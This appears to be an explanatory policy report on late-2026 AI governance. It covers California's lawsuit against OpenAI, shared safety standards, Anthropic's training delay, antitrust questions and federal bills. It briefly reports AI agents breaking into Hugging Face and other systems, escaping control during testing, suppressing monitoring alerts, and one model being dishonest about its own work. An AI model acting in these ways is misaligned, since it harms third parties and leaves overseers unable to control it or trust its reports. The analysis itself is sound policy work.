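On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. It was the first state lawsuit over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

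Neither claim is a direct action under SB 53 for breaking a framework, although the state could still argue that a violation of SB 53 was one of the unlawful practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does use OpenAI's own standards as evidence. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Because the accusation is deception, it does not depend on which OpenAI document contained the promise. A company can therefore face legal action over a voluntary standard even if it keeps that standard out of the framework it publishes under SB 53.

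SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. The agents were running on experimental models, while OpenAI's legal framework mainly covers released ones. The framework's most relevant line is probably "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections, but it appears in a passage about threats from OpenAI's own staff. SB 53's duty to report serious incidents is also narrow. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe occurs, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

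The older laws also let the state ask for more. Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the other two orders could matter far more to OpenAI.

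Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI company has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own systems. Those reports support OpenAI's point about being singled out, but they do not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed them.

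Bonta drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Other companies may conclude that such openness gives prosecutors evidence. Yet Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from his investigators. And saying little would not have kept some incidents secret, since AI companies disclosed them only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters.

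The deception claim gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that had never promised to monitor its agents would be harder to accuse of deception. The nuisance claim depends on the danger from OpenAI's testing, so the state could bring a similar claim against a company that had promised nothing.

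## The 2026 attempts at a standard shared by competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the second half of 2026, and both asked for rules that would bind their rivals as well. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had written in an open letter that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to help develop ways to slow all the leading developers together, but not to start slowing them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

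In the first version of the two-company example, both companies would gain from a shared standard, but each could gain more by secretly breaking it. Someone therefore has to detect and penalize breaches.

### A regulator run by its members

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the tests would need a lot of computing power and highly paid experts. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

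Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In late September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies had then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

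The plan did not specify what the Authority could do to a member that failed to meet its standards. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. An AI company expelled from a purely private body could keep selling its models. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness, and it expelled no members for poor performance in its first ten years. The Authority might still have some influence if large customers or insurers required its certificate.

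There is no reliable evidence that the Authority had begun work by early December. After both companies published essays on 30 November, Business Standard wrote that the shared standards and evaluations OpenAI wanted had yet to be established. So even if the three companies had formally founded the Authority by then, they did not yet have a common standard to follow.

A broader group signed a weaker agreement on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce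 it in court, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits under very different standards. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, which probably made it easier for Meta and Nvidia to sign. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

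### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this let others check what Anthropic was doing but did not slow the company down.

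Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received this access, while Anthropic's other evaluators had less access and narrower rights to publish.

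Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), though the four assessors OpenAI admitted in November got less. His promise is a good example of what Amodei calls a race to the top. Amodei says much of the pressure comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

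Evaluators could also make a shared standard more credible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. With their permission, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing how. This would be useful to Anthropic because, under its current policy, its promises to delay a model depend on evidence about rivals that it usually lacks.

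### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

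Anthropic continued small-scale research and development while it delayed pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers may slow the development of new models for longer than the delay, because some of these staff will not be back in their old jobs in January.

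Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic led by three months, it could lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. It would lose less if it kept improving its existing models in the meantime, or if its rivals were also waiting.

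*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, and that new Claude models went on sale as usual in September and November. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could also confirm the dates if Anthropic showed them its schedule.

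Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because the shares joined the MSCI global indexes that day and index funds had to buy them. Still, investors evidently did not consider six weeks a serious loss.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research once it has established that internal use is safe. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Amodei describes this experiment as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement.

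Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50–75% of the time. Progress would slow by less than those percentages, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

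Tech Trenches doubts that the 14-day rule will restrain Anthropic much, because the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety but also makes it a better research assistant.

### What Anthropic will not do alone

In its prospectus, Anthropic was less enthusiastic about acting alone. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan only if the whole industry did. He also took it to mean that Anthropic's main business plan was to automate AI research, and that the company would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

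A company that needs to automate AI research to survive cannot easily promise to limit that automation. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will slow down alone to some extent, since it chose the delay before it filed the prospectus. But Anthropic has set itself no minimum standard for resuming, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the wait it wants for everybody.

OpenAI took a similar position on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that no developer should pass any of a series of capability thresholds until it had demonstrated sufficient safeguards. They also proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI called shared standards essential to keep progress from putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, but it did not promise to stop at any threshold on its own.

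| Measure | What a company does alone | What it wants for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access, and OpenAI gives four assessors narrower access | A law requiring employee-like access (Amodei) |
| Delays in training | Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Power for the authorities to block training if safeguards are inadequate (Amodei) |
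| Wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Anthropic waits 14 days, as an experiment | About 60 to 90 days (Amodei) |
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress | No progress past a threshold without sufficient safeguards (Altman and Brockman) |

Both companies are asking for something close to the if-then commitment that Anthropic gave up in February, except that this one would also bind their competitors. That fits Anthropic's explanation that it withdrew the promise because of competition, but it is limited evidence, since asking for a rule is much easier than following one.

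### Meta's refusal

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. He argued that every company already has reason to move at a safe pace, because customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and courts will hold companies liable for harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as quoted in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026). He added that Meta used most of its computing power for products rather than self-improving AI, and that other companies could do the same.

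Zuckerberg had some evidence that AI labs can self-regulate. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait. That is longer than Anthropic's six weeks. But Meta had no lead to give up, because it reached the frontier only later, with the models that Fortune covered in October.

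His argument works best for faults that customers notice, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work. It works less well for an agent that serves its customer well while breaking into somebody else's computers, because the customer may never find out. Liability covers some of that harm, but not catastrophes too large for a company to pay for. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

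*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that Meta's progress had ended any hope of pacing the frontier, since coordination fails if one party does not comply. That is not true in general. If each careless company adds a separate risk, an agreement without Meta still removes the risk from the companies that join. The agreement is much more likely to fail if one careless company can cause a disaster for everyone, or if Meta takes so many customers that the others abandon the agreement. Meta signed the White House accord two weeks later, which suggests that it objects more to limits on speed than to common safety standards.

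### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and competitors may agree on many technical standards. A common method of testing for bioweapons knowledge would probably be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to improve products more slowly is riskier, because customers would get worse products than they would under competition.

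Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government to consider waivers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, soon responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Altman argued that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

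On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Agreeing with a rival's essay is very different from agreeing to act together, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei published his essay. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers reluctant to let rival companies discuss their training schedules.

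The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use it to tell companies which discussions are safe without giving them general permission to collude, though private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 days would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

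### The charge that large companies would entrench themselves

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position.

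The danger to smaller companies depends on the rule. Audits have a large fixed cost, which burdens small companies more. If certification cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a company that earned $200 million a year. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would instead slow the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up.

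Amodei answers this by limiting his proposed law to companies at or near the frontier and having the government, or auditors it licenses, test their models. This would protect most small developers and take the final decision away from their larger rivals. Gomez's charge is stronger against the Authority, because the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight. If they wrote the tests and certified the auditors, a competitor would have good reason to fear that the standards would suit the three companies' methods.

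### Chinese developers outside the scheme

No Chinese company is among the Authority's three planners or the accord's six signatories. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In the example of a new model every 120 days, if each day of waiting delayed the next model by a day, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 180 to 270 days over three models, which could use up most or all of the lead. The real loss would be smaller because other research would continue, but could still be large.

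Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting American models from theft, and stopping rivals from training on their outputs without permission. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's measures would slow Chinese developers without their consent, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

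More modest cooperation looks easier. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was training its models.

### Agreeing on what to measure

A rule that applies at a capability threshold requires a measure that works for every company's models. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then

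perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their raw perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose model A splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while model B splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 5. A needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per token to identify the right one, or 500 bits for the passage. B needs log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per token, or about 464 for the passage. B therefore predicts the passage better, although its perplexity looks worse. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring bits per character instead.

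Other problems are harder to solve. A model that saw the test passage during training will score too well, so the companies would need a shared text that none of them had trained on. They would also have to agree on the kind of text, because a model may be better at predicting computer code than biology papers. The record OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) uses the company's private code, which its rivals cannot test their models on. Perplexity also does not capture everything that makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much more effective at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable.

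OpenAI suggests that developers should pass the first threshold only if they can still monitor their models well. A company's right to continue would then depend on a safeguard rather than on perplexity alone. But nobody has agreed on how much monitoring is enough, or how to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor.

### What the federal bills would make binding

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills by 4 December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Evaluators could then stop a release, a power the Authority's planners had not given them. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, as Amodei wants.

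The three bills are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a careful company would no longer lose sales to a rival that skipped the tests. That requirement would not by itself slow a company that kept its best model for internal research.

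The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be 6 to 12 months away.
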